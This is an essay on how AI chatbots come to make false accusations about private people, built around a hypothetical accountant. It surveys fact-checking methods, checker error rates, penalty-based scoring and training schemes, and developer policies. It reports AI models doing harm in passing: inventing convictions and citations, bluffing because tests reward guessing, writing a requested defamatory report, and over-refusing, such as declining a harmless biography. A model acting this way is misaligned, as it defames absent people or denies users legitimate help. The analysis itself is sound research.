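Carelessly splitting a sentence into separate claims can cause mistaken identity. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence that calls Stephen Miller, Donald Trump's adviser, the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A tool might reduce it to "Miller has been described as an architect" and then find support on a page about John Miller, who designs buildings. *Molecular Facts* (2024) proposes adding just enough detail to each claim, such as a place, an occupation or a period, to pick out one person.

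An AI system can reduce the cost of checking by identifying the damaging claims and running web searches only for those. According to *VEX-Bench* (2026), the cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, but checking it cost more than 20 cents. Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost on average. A system could show "Tennick studied in Leeds" without a search but look up "Tennick went to prison". It would also have to recognise insinuation, such as "she left the firm a week before the audit", which implies wrongdoing without stating it.

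### Checking by memory and checking by search

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method, Chain-of-Verification, that lets a model check its draft without a search engine. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test it, answers them, and then writes a revised answer. The method worked better when the model answered the questions without access to the draft, because it was then less likely to repeat its mistakes. In one example, a draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but the model answered "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born.

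On biographies by Llama 65B, an older open model, the share of supported claims rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. On average, each biography therefore had roughly half as many unsupported claims and only about 5% fewer supported ones. But the method relies on information the model learned in training, and a model has no reliable information about Tennick. Yes-or-no questions also worked less well, and ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained, so "Did Tennick go to prison?" would be a poor test.

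SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) added web searches in 2024. As *ElementCheck* (2026) summarises it, a language model splits a long answer into single facts, writes search queries for each one and judges whether the results support it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on harder material, claims from AI-written research reports, and it gave the right verdict on only 55.9% of them. SAFE works from short search snippets, and checkers of this type often call a claim unsupported when they find nothing.

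The researchers' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, retrieves whole documents, generates follow-up questions about them and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. It got 83.4% of verdicts right with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

Finding the evidence is often harder than judging it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a model on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. The model was right on 38.1% after one search, 47.6% when it could search again, and 87.3% when the researchers gave it the right evidence. But making more model calls does not always help. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared a single pass with an agent that made almost nine model calls per claim. The agent scored higher than the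 single pass on one set of Wikipedia claims (65.3% against 63.4%) and lower on another (49.4% against 52.4%).

Users also have to wait for these checks. *VeriFastScore* (2025) cut the time for checking a long answer to 23 seconds, from about 104 with an older tool. The baker might accept that delay while a claim that her accountant is a criminal is checked, but people expect a search summary almost at once.

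A quicker option is to monitor the model while it writes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a small add-on that used signals from inside Llama-3.3-70B to flag invented names, dates and citations. It scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a detector might catch a made-up court case, but it would probably miss a real case that the model copied from a page about somebody else.

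### A supported claim can still be false

The Munich judges thought Google could at least have compared its AI Overview with its source pages. That comparison checks whether the pages support a claim, but not whether the claim is true, so a faithful summary of a newspaper's false report that Tennick stole from clients would pass.

A developer could reduce that risk by restricting the system to reputable sources. This would do less to prevent misreadings. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the pages Google cited had little to do with whether its Overviews reported them accurately.

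Many systems fail even the support test. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts. These figures may be too low because the automatic judge counted uncertain cases as failures. Stronger models have also come out since.

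The models' citations got worse when the researchers let them do more research. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered GPT-5.4's score from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much to combine.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found where similar errors arose in three open-source research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that copied passages from single pages made mistakes in 3.8% of its sampled outputs. The component that summarised all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62.0%, counting both lost citations and unsupported statements. Summarising pages together could easily mix up two people with the same name, so a careful system would first label each page with the person it concerns.

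Dead links are the easiest problem to catch. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented. Robby Starbuck says none of the links Google's chatbot gave for its accusations worked, and a program could have discovered that by trying to open them.

### Two women called Orla Tennick

Suppose the baker's chatbot can search the web and drafts this answer: "Orla Tennick runs an accountancy practice in Millbrook. In 2019 she pleaded guilty to defrauding two clients and served eight months in prison. A former client has also accused her of overcharging."

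| Claim | What the cited page contains | Does the page support the claim? | Is it about the same person? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She runs an accountancy practice in Millbrook | Her practice's website, which gives her name and town and says she has worked there since 2011 | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| She pleaded guilty in 2019 to defrauding two clients | A court report about Orla Tennick, 58, a mortgage adviser from Easton, who pleaded guilty to this | Yes | No | Delete |
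| She served eight months in prison | The same court report, which gives an eight-month suspended sentence | No | No | Delete |
| A former client accused her of overcharging | An anonymous post that complains about "Orla Tennick" but gives no town or job | Yes | Unknown | Delete |

Three of the four claims pass a simple support check, including the most damaging one. Only the first still passes when the software also checks whom each page is about. The mortgage adviser's job and town would not alone prove that she is a different person, since people move and change careers, but the website places the accountant in Millbrook throughout 2019. Nothing connects the anonymous post to either woman, and a damaging claim should not pass when its subject is uncertain.

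Chiang and Lee's *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) introduced an automatic version of this check. Software groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the person who best fits the group, and tests every claim against that person's Wikipedia page alone. The researchers collected 500 names, shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia, and human annotators checked 100 biographies per model. For Llama-2-13b-chat, Wikipedia supported 94.8% of the claims when each could match any page with the right name, but only 78.4% when they all had to fit one person. The score for ChatGPT, which usually wrote a separate biography for each person, fell less, from 98.3% to 92.1%.

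Those models are old, but the problem does not depend on the model, because a name alone contains too little information. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on pairs of historical people from the Mongol world. On the five pairs with identical names, every model scored zero when it saw only the names. With evidence from historical sources, the models got 88% to 100% right on 98 pairs whose names came from different languages.

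Even when a model has evidence, words shared between the claim and the evidence can mislead it. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) identifies this as the most common error on LLM-AggreFact, a standard collection of claims paired with documents. An exact match on a full name is a strong version of the same problem.

Wikipedia gives each person a separate page, but software that searches the open web must first work out which pages are about the same person. Chiang and Lee suggest following links, for example from a professional profile to a personal homepage, but acknowledge that this may fail when pages contain too little detail.

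A system can also settle the person's identity before writing anything. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that compiles well-known people's published work. The tool uses one web search and one model call to judge whether a name is ambiguous, and if it is, the user picks the right person or the program stops. A chatbot could ask the baker which Orla Tennick she means. But this only works if the search finds both women. If Tennick has no website and the fraudster has been in the news, the name will look unique.

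The chatbot must also decide what to tell the baker about the fraudster. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) recommends giving several answers when a question is ambiguous, and filtering out sources that are wrong. But saying only that "one Orla Tennick pleaded guilty to fraud" would leave the baker guessing whether that was the accountant. If the system mentions the case at all, it should state that the defendant was a mortgage adviser from Easton and not the accountant in Millbrook. This might even help the accountant, because the baker could otherwise find the court report herself and draw the wrong conclusion.

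### How many errors get through

A checker can pass a false claim or reject a true one. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Do Rosario and Atef of the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai gave GPT-6 Astra 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, each with the document to check it against. The model passed 14% of the unsupported claims, and the paper's other counts imply that it rejected 79 of the 297 supported ones, or about 27%. Huang and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1. Those figures imply that it passed about 25% of unsupported claims and rejected 12% of supported ones.

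The table applies these rates to 10,000 damaging claims, of which 500 are false. It treats "supported" as "true", which overstates the checkers' accuracy.

| | GPT-6 Astra | DeepFact-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that get through | 14% of 500 = 70 | 25% of 500 = 125 |
| True claims wrongly rejected | 27% of 9,500 = 2,565 | 12% of 9,500 = 1,140 |
| Cost | about $89 | about $11,600 |

Astra and DeepFact-Eval were tested on different claims, and Astra received the right document while DeepFact-Eval had to find its own evidence, so the columns do not show which checker is better. Neither test focused on accusations against people.

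Either checker would stop most of the false claims. But true claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1 in the example, so about six in seven of the claims rejected at Astra's rates would be true. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested tools for catching invented citations, likewise concludes that checking with a language model is useful mainly where errors are common or where a human reviews the flagged items.

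Some of the apparent errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined items from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and found about 16% of them ambiguous or mislabelled. In one type of ambiguous item, the claim gives a person's full name but the document does not. That hardly matters in ordinary summaries, but when the claim is that someone was convicted of a crime, it could determine whether the system names the right person.

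A developer can also combine several checkers. *GauntletScore* (2026) breaks each claim into parts, checks every part with more than one checker, and matches the best published results on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. Requiring all the checkers to agree before the user sees an accusation would let fewer false claims through but also reject more true ones.

How strict the check should be depends on the claim. Leaving out a true sentence about someone's career does the reader little harm, but if the system leaves out a true fraud conviction, the baker could lose her savings. If it reports a conviction that never happened, Tennick could lose her livelihood, and she has no say in where the developer sets the threshold.

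### Allegations, acquittals, jokes and copies

A checker should treat a complaint, a charge, a plea, a verdict and a settlement as different claims, none of which proves the next. The AI systems in Sergii Grybniak's lawsuits reportedly failed to make that distinction. When a draft overstates the evidence, the software can often correct it by attributing the claim, as in "The SEC accused Grybniak of fraud, and he settled without admitting or denying it."

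Attributing a claim to its source makes a sentence more accurate but does not always make it safe, because English law generally holds people responsible for libels they repeat. A regulator's public complaint may justify an attributed sentence, but an anonymous post about Tennick would not, even if the answer described the post correctly.

Before showing a claim about an old criminal charge, the software should compare dates and run a second search for dropped charges, acquittals and successful appeals. A 2019 article about a woman's arrest will still support "she faces trial for fraud" even if a jury acquitted her in 2021. If the software finds no outcome, it can support only that she was charged in 2019 and that the result is unknown. For a private person, it may be fairer to leave the charge out.

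Ordinary fact-checking is sometimes more relaxed about dates. A worked example in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) treats an estimate of 53.52% for 2022, alongside World Bank and UN data, as close enough to support a claim of 52% for 2020. A two-year gap can matter more in a criminal case, because a defendant may be charged and then acquitted within that time.

A checker that only compares a claim with its source can approve a false claim taken from satire, because the claim does appear in the article. Retrieval makes this worse when it extracts one paragraph without the publication's name or the notice at the foot of the page. To catch satire, the checker needs the whole page and some information about who publishes it.

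An accusation that appears on ten websites can look corroborated, but nine of them may have copied the first, or an AI agent may have posted a chatbot's invention that others picked up. Software can look for shared wording, follow links back and compare dates, then count all the copies as one source. If it cannot find where the story began, it should not treat the number of pages as evidence.

Someone with almost no web record presents the opposite problem, because a search may find nothing whether the person has no convictions or has one that was reported only in a printed local paper. SAFE's tendency to reject claims that a search doesn't confirm lowered its score on research reports. Here that tendency would protect Tennick, but it would also hide some real convictions.

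Some models already handle the easier version of this case without a checker. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model of that name, includes a test on made-up lawsuits against private people. The model almost always rejected the false premise, except in a language with little training text. It also mostly refused to write about such people or added disclaimers, though its behaviour varied considerably by name and language.

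### What a person with a telephone can add

A human fact-checker can phone the court clerk, pay for a file that isn't online and ask for the defendant's date of birth. The fact-checker can also phone Tennick and learn that Tennick has never lived in Easton. A model with search tools can read far more pages than a person can, in more languages and at any hour, and can compare every sentence with its source without getting tired. It can also query a court register that is online and open to software.

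Developers can also connect a model to email or a phone line so that it can make enquiries. But a clerk may want identification or a visit in person, and a reply that takes two days comes too late for a short chat. These enquiries suit an agent preparing a background report better than a chatbot answering a quick question.

People are not always better than AI systems at checking claims against written evidence. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to judge claims in their own fields, and the specialists were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI agents, they were right on 90.9%. They gave up a correct answer because of a wrong agent in only 2.8% of cases. These were scientific claims, most of them deliberately altered, so the result may not apply to journalism. It does suggest that an editor would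 benefit from seeing the software's evidence as well as its verdict.

Better software will not help if the evidence isn't online. If only a paper record at the courthouse shows that the Orla Tennick who was convicted was a 58-year-old mortgage adviser, someone has to ask the courthouse for it.

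## Can a model be trained to withhold an accusation it cannot support?

Checking a finished draft takes time and money, and some false accusations still get through. It would be better if the model did not write them in the first place. Whether it writes them depends partly on what its developer rewards during training and on the tests that developers compete to do well on.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, explains why models make errors about rarely mentioned people and examines why later training doesn't remove those errors. It compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student should never leave a blank, because even a wild guess might earn a point. Most AI tests work this way. Of ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave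 partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer containing made-up facts. Web search does not remove the incentive, since a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing.

When the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

OpenAI's PersonQA results, which cover questions about people, show the effect of the marking scheme. The table converts them into points per 100 questions under different penalties for a wrong answer.

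| Model | No penalty | 1 point per error | 3 points per error | 9 points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 31 | −1 | −97 |
| o3 | 59 | 26 | −40 | −238 |
| o4-mini | 36 | −12 | −108 | −396 |
| A model that never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, o3 scores well above the older o1. A one-point penalty reverses their order, and at three points a model that never answers outscores them all. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had not told the models that errors would be penalized. But a developer that looks only at the no-penalty scores in the first column will release o3 and count it as progress.

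### Making errors cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose that testers choose a confidence threshold, t, and state it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then:

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, only when p > t.

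With t at 0.5, an error loses one point, and with t at 0.9 it loses nine. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as two points, but its formula gives three.) Some exams have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

The researchers want the threshold written into each question because a hidden penalty forces developers to guess how cautious their model should be. With a stated threshold, one model can do well at every threshold by answering more freely when the penalty for errors is low. They also want stated thresholds added to the well-known tests, because a separate honesty test would achieve little if every other test still rewarded bluffing.

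Their scheme treats serious and trivial errors alike. Editors consider how serious an allegation is, and Lord Nicholls put the seriousness of the allegation first on his list in *Reynolds*. A developer could account for seriousness by raising t for claims that would do more damage if false. The thresholds below are illustrative, and in each row the model is 90% confident.

| Claim about Orla Tennick | t | Points lost if wrong | Average score at p = 0.9 | Action |
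|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Leeds | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | State it |
| Her last employer dismissed her | 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 | State it |
| She committed fraud | 0.95 | 19 | −1.0 | Withhold it |

At a threshold of 0.95, one false accusation cancels out 19 true ones. The jurist William Blackstone set a similar standard when he said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a scoring rule, his ratio gives a threshold t of 10/11, or about 0.91, which the fraud claim still narrowly misses.

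The scoring would have to assess each claim separately. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a biography could count as an error if it contains any falsehood. But if a biography has 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 82%. A strict confidence threshold for the whole text would suppress all 20 claims, including basic ones such as the person's birthplace.

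Kalai and colleagues considered penalties that reflect real-world harm and called them ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the product and its users. This is a good objection to using such penalties in an industry-wide test. It applies less to a single developer, which knows its own product and could start with a short list of grave accusations, such as crimes, sexual misconduct and professional dishonesty.

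### Training with a penalty

Researchers have trained models with simpler versions of this rule, often using a method called GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and the software scores the answers and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely.

*TruthRL* (2025) describes training with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.5. Suppose the model answers a question about Tennick once with "I don't know" and once with an invented conviction. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both answers the same score, so the model learns nothing from the difference. The three-way reward gives them 0 and −1, so the abstention scores above their average of −0.5 and the model becomes more likely to abstain. During training,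 abstentions rose steadily in one group of questions and fell in another, so the reward did not simply make the model abstain more on every question.

*KARL* (2026) reports worse results with the same three values. The researchers wanted a model that abstains only when it would probably be wrong, but fixed rewards led to what they call "abstention collapse". Their alternative accounts for what the model appears to know.

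Judging by the arithmetic, a collapse can happen when a model starts out getting fewer than half of its answers right. Abstaining then scores better on average than answering, so training pushes the model towards abstaining in general. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all score 0, none beats the average, and the reward provides no signal to start answering again. The title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) refers to this loss of signal. (The KL anchor is a penalty that normally stops a model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.) A 19-point penalty for false accusations would presumably make such a collapse more likely.

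The model also learns nothing from a question if all the sampled answers invent a conviction, because they all score −1. A developer would first have to get the model to abstain some of the time, for example by showing it examples of abstaining.

Developers can also adjust the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, an error scores 0 and "I don't know" scores 0.8, the model gets a higher expected score by answering only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning this reward gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination in several models. The experiments included mathematics problems, which software can grade, but there is no answer key for accusations against real people.

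Another approach is to have the model state a probability and penalise the squared gap between that number and the outcome, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90% sure loses 0.01 points if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so it does best by reporting its real chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues cite work on training models to reason about their own uncertainty. A product could then compare the stated probability with a threshold for each kind of claim, and the developer could change the thresholds without retraining the model.

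Teaching the model more facts is a less reliable solution. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training on new information reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them. They also cite theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

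None of these reward schemes weights an error by the harm it does to the person described. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) comes closest. It sets the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, by field, which gives a confidence threshold of λ/(1 + λ), the same rule as Kalai's in different notation. The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, so a model should offer a diagnosis only if it is about 99% sure. But a field is too broad a category for Tennick's purposes, because her birthplace and her supposed fraud could appear in the same biography.

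A measure that includes severity can also miss the harm to a person. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) scores the harm from made-up claims when software rewrites web documents. A language model counts the unsupported claims in each rewrite and rates their severity from 1 to 5, based on how central the fabrication is to the text. The harm score is the share of rewrites with unsupported claims, multiplied by the average severity of those claims after it is converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If half the rewrites contain such claims and their average severity is 3, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An invented battery life could rate highly in a phone advert, while an invented conviction mentioned in passing in a company profile might rate low.

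### What developers tell their models about real people

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" that social media may then amplify as an example of a mistake. It ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That order agrees with a scoring rule that penalises errors, although OpenAI attaches no numbers to it. The model should also leave out any detail that it is unsure of and the answer doesn't need. This would remove the year and the length of Tennick's supposed prison sentence, but not the conviction itself, because the baker asked about it.

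OpenAI asks for more caution when an error would have worse consequences, but its guidance on expressing uncertainty describes these as consequences for the user. If a chatbot falsely accuses Tennick, the baker loses very little, since she can hire another accountant. OpenAI's separate rule on accuracy takes some account of Tennick's interests by referring back to the passage about damaging information, but OpenAI doesn't explain how a model should weigh them against the baker's wish for an answer.

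The rules also differ in how easily they can be overridden. Users and the companies that build on OpenAI's models cannot override the privacy rule, but they can override the accuracy rule with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override the rule on expressing uncertainty.

Under the privacy rule, a model must not hand over someone's private or sensitive details, even when a determined user could find them on the internet. The model may share facts about public figures if they are already widely available and disclosing them is "unlikely to cause harm". Read literally, this could exclude a minister's bribery conviction, because publicising it would harm the minister. OpenAI evidently doesn't intend that, since it also tells models never to avoid a topic solely because the topic is sensitive or controversial.

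Those passages come from the October 2025 edition. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Spec on 18 August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question about "the allegations" against the poet Asa Benveniste had such a premise, and it led o3 to mention "the recent claims".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on specific rules. Anthropic tells its model, Claude, to treat text from unreliable websites with appropriate scepticism, which should help when the only evidence against Tennick is an anonymous post. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, on the blog thezvi, quotes a list of honesty requirements that includes being "calibrated", meaning that the model's confidence should match the evidence. But Anthropic also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe,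 and that too much caution is as real a risk as harm or dishonesty.

Anthropic distinguishes the people Claude works for from others whose interests Claude should consider, such as the other side in a negotiation or the other speaker when Claude translates a conversation. These people are in the conversation and can object to what Claude writes. Tennick isn't there, and it is less clear how much weight Claude should give her interests under that guidance. Businesses that build products on Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies and take responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms, so part of the duty falls on them.

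A written rule is not evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, although it has argued that publishing expectations gives people something concrete to examine and question. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI was collecting to test how well models follow each principle. *SpecEval* (2025) also tests models against written specifications. The most useful results for Tennick would be the error rate for accusations against private people and the share of true accusations that the model withheld.

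*Apertus 1.5* comes closest to testing half of this question, which is whether a model withholds accusations it can't support. The model mostly passed a test about made-up lawsuits. But a model that refused every question about lawsuits would also have passed, so the test doesn't measure how the model handles true accusations. A developer that trained only on invented lawsuits could easily produce a model that refuses all such questions.

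### When the model's confidence is wrong

The threshold protects Tennick only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 97% confident in each of a set of accusations, but only 80% of them are true. At a threshold of 0.95, its confidence implies an average gain of 0.4 points per accusation, but it would actually lose an average of 3. Strict thresholds make this problem worse because they penalize each mistake so heavily.

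A model can be overconfident for several reasons. The probability of the word "guilty" after "Orla Tennick pleaded" measures how well the word fits the sentence, not whether she did it. A court report about another person with the same name would also raise the model's confidence, and so would ten websites that copied one false story.

The model's confidence can still be useful. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found a model's internal signals, and its answers when asked directly, help predict whether it is right. They also propose testing its behaviour without asking for a probability. A tester puts the same questions to the model with different confidence thresholds and counts the errors. At a threshold of 0.9, no more than about 10% of the answers it chooses to give should be wrong.

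This is harder to do for the claims that matter most. If a well-calibrated model states 200 accusations with 99% confidence, about two should be false, but there could easily be none or four by chance. A tester would need many more cases to distinguish a well-calibrated model from a slightly overconfident one. The cases would also have to include people like Tennick, since a model could be well calibrated on senators but not on accountants. Until a developer has such evidence, it would be safer to require a source for every serious accusation, however confident the model is.

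### True accusations against powerful people

Withholding accusations also protects the guilty. Of 1,000 accusations to which a well-calibrated model assigns a 90% probability, 900 would be true and 100 false. A 95% threshold would block all 1,000. Newspapers accept the loss of some true accusations, but a chatbot that never mentions bribery would benefit politicians who have taken bribes.

Models have already erred toward saying too little when much less was at stake than an accusation. In 2025, for example, Claude Opus 4 declined to write a biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames.

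A model with a strict threshold for making accusations should usually still be able to state well-documented wrongdoing. It can be almost certain about Richard Nixon's part in Watergate because so many reliable sources describe it. The difficult cases are new allegations against a politician that rest on one newspaper's investigation. The model could often attribute the allegation to the newspaper and include the politician's denial. It would then need to be confident that the newspaper reported the allegation and that the report was responsible enough to repeat, but not that the politician was guilty.

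The scoring rule can also account for the public interest. If a correct statement earns b points and an error loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when p > c/(b + c). With c at 19 and b at 1, the threshold is 0.95. If a true report about a minister earns 5 points because voters need to know, the threshold falls to 19/24, or about 0.79. These numbers are again illustrations. Someone at the company would have to choose them, and a government could press for higher thresholds for its own members. Publishing the thresholds would make such pressure harder to hide.

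A lower threshold for public figures would also fit American law, which requires them to prove actual malice in defamation cases. But it shouldn't apply to every claim about them, because a made-up sexual assault allegation against a senator doesn't help voters.

### Hedges and refusals that accuse

A model that loses points for false statements might learn to write vague ones. "Tennick may have faced questions about client money" can lose her the bakery's business just as surely as a flat accusation. *TruthRL* gives 0 points to an uncertain answer, so if the grading software classes this sentence as uncertain, the model can accuse her without losing points. OpenAI's ranking handles this better because it ranks a hedged wrong answer below no answer.

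The marker should therefore work out what a reader like the baker would take from the sentence, and apply the penalty for that claim. This would be difficult to automate, because judges disagree about implied meanings too. A language model marking the answers may well miss an insinuation, since Kalai and colleagues note that such a marker may sometimes accept a bluff as correct.

OpenAI prefers everyday phrases such as "I think" and "it might be" to percentages, unless the user asks for numbers. This makes sense for a question about the population of Paraguay, but if the system says Tennick "might be a fraudster", the baker can't tell whether the chance is 2% or 60%. A percentage would hardly be fairer to her, because even a 2% chance of fraud would be alarming in an accountant. If the system has no evidence about her, it should leave the accusation out.

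Refusals need similar care, because "I can't discuss Orla Tennick's criminal record" suggests that she has one. OpenAI warns of a related problem in its rules on confidential information, where someone can treat a refusal as confirmation of a correct guess. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model give the same kind of answer about everyone for whom it finds nothing reliable. "I found no reliable report that the accountant Orla Tennick has been convicted of anything, but I can't search every court record" would be accurate if the system had searched, and it would point the baker to court records.

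### Users who ask for the accusation

Some users deliberately ask for a false accusation. *HarmProfile* (2026) includes a request for a defamatory report about an invented environmental crime by Elon Musk. The open model Qwen3.6-35B wrote the report and used the word "allegedly". A confidence threshold does not address such requests, because the user hasn't asked the model what is true. A perfectly calibrated model could assign the story a probability close to zero and still write it as instructed. The developer would have to train the model separately to refuse.

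A blanket refusal would block many legitimate requests. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether safety filters apply a given policy correctly, lists some that come close to defamation. They include a harsh restaurant review based on a real visit, a comic speech about a public figure, and a public disclosure of corporate misconduct. The reviewer has first-hand knowledge of the restaurant visit that the model lacks, so the model's low confidence in the claims is a poor reason to refuse.

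For a request like that, the model can help the user express what they know without adding to it. If a former client asks for a complaint about Tennick's fees, the draft can describe the bills the client received, but it should not add a second victim or change "overcharged" to "stole". OpenAI sets a similar limit for sensitive material that a user supplies, such as private data, which the model may translate or rephrase but should not fill in where parts are missing.

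Satire is more difficult. OpenAI lets a model invent government statistics for a satirical article because this isn't lying if the user doesn't expect the truth. The user knows the statistics are invented, but someone who later sees a screenshot may not. An invented unemployment rate harms no particular person, but an invented arrest could harm the person named, so it needs either a fictional name or a story so absurd that no reader could believe it.

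*SafePyramid* also lists an exposé of a local business owner's alleged unethical practices, based on anonymous tips. The model can't tell whether the user is a careful reporter or a rival with a grudge. It can still ask what the tipsters saw firsthand and whether any documents support their claims, and it can mark the unproved parts of the draft. If the user says there are no documents and asks for the accusations to be stated as fact, the model should decline to write that version.

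## Can the person be heard, or an editor approve, before the statement appears?

Training and automatic checks can make a false accusation less likely, but they don't give Orla Tennick a chance to respond to it or an editor a chance to review it. A careful newspaper does both before it publishes. Both steps require a person and take time, while a chatbot normally answers in seconds.

### What the law requires

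Journalists usually contact the people they accuse, but the law rarely requires them to. In 2008 Max Mosley, then president of the FIA, the governing body of world motor sport, won £60,000 from the *News of the World*, a British tabloid, over articles and videos about his extramarital sex life. 5RB's *Pre-notification of privacy subjects unnecessary, Strasbourg court rules* calls this the highest award of general damages for misuse of private information, but Mosley considered it inadequate. He wanted a law requiring the media to warn people before disclosing private facts about them, so they had time to ask a judge for an injunction.

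In *Case of Mosley v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to private life does not require a law making editors warn people before publishing stories about them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the court reasoned that punitive fines or criminal penalties might make editors comply but would also discourage political and investigative reporting. The court doubted that a duty to warn would be effective, and it gave the UK wide discretion. 5RB's *Mosley v UK* adds that no other Council of Europe member state had such a duty.

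Mosley complained about privacy, which nobody can restore after publication. A correction can undo some of the damage from a falsehood, so the case for requiring a warning before publication looks weaker in defamation. But that is true only if the person finds out about the statement. Unlike Mosley, who could read the *News of the World*, Tennick will never see the baker's chat.

American newspapers do not even have to print a reply afterwards. Florida once gave political candidates a right to answer newspapers that attacked their character or record. The paper had to print the reply free of charge, at equal length and as prominently as the original, according to Princeton University's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* ran two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, and refused to print his answer. The U.S. Supreme Court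 struck down the law in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), unanimously according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*. The Court called a responsible press desirable but said that press responsibility "is not mandated by the Constitution". No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answers have the same protection, but the ruling leaves an AI company free to offer a reply voluntarily.

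The EU's audiovisual directive, in the chapter *Right of Reply in Television Broadcasting*, gives anyone whose reputation suffers because a programme stated incorrect facts a right of reply or an equivalent remedy. The broadcaster must transmit the reply within a reasonable time after the person substantiates the request, and in a manner that suits the original broadcast. This makes sense for television because many of the same viewers will probably be watching next week, but the baker may never ask a chatbot about Tennick again.

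### Why a chatbot can't ring Tennick first

Tennick might take a day to answer a request for comment, or delete it as spam. The chatbot could answer the rest of the baker's question and hold back only the accusation. But if it explained that it was waiting for Tennick to respond to an allegation, the baker would probably hire somebody else before learning what the allegation was.

The volume of requests would also be enormous. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day about named people, and 1% of them contain a serious accusation, true or false (both figures are invented). It would have to send 100,000 requests for comment every day. A minister in a scandal could receive thousands of them, nearly all about the same allegation.

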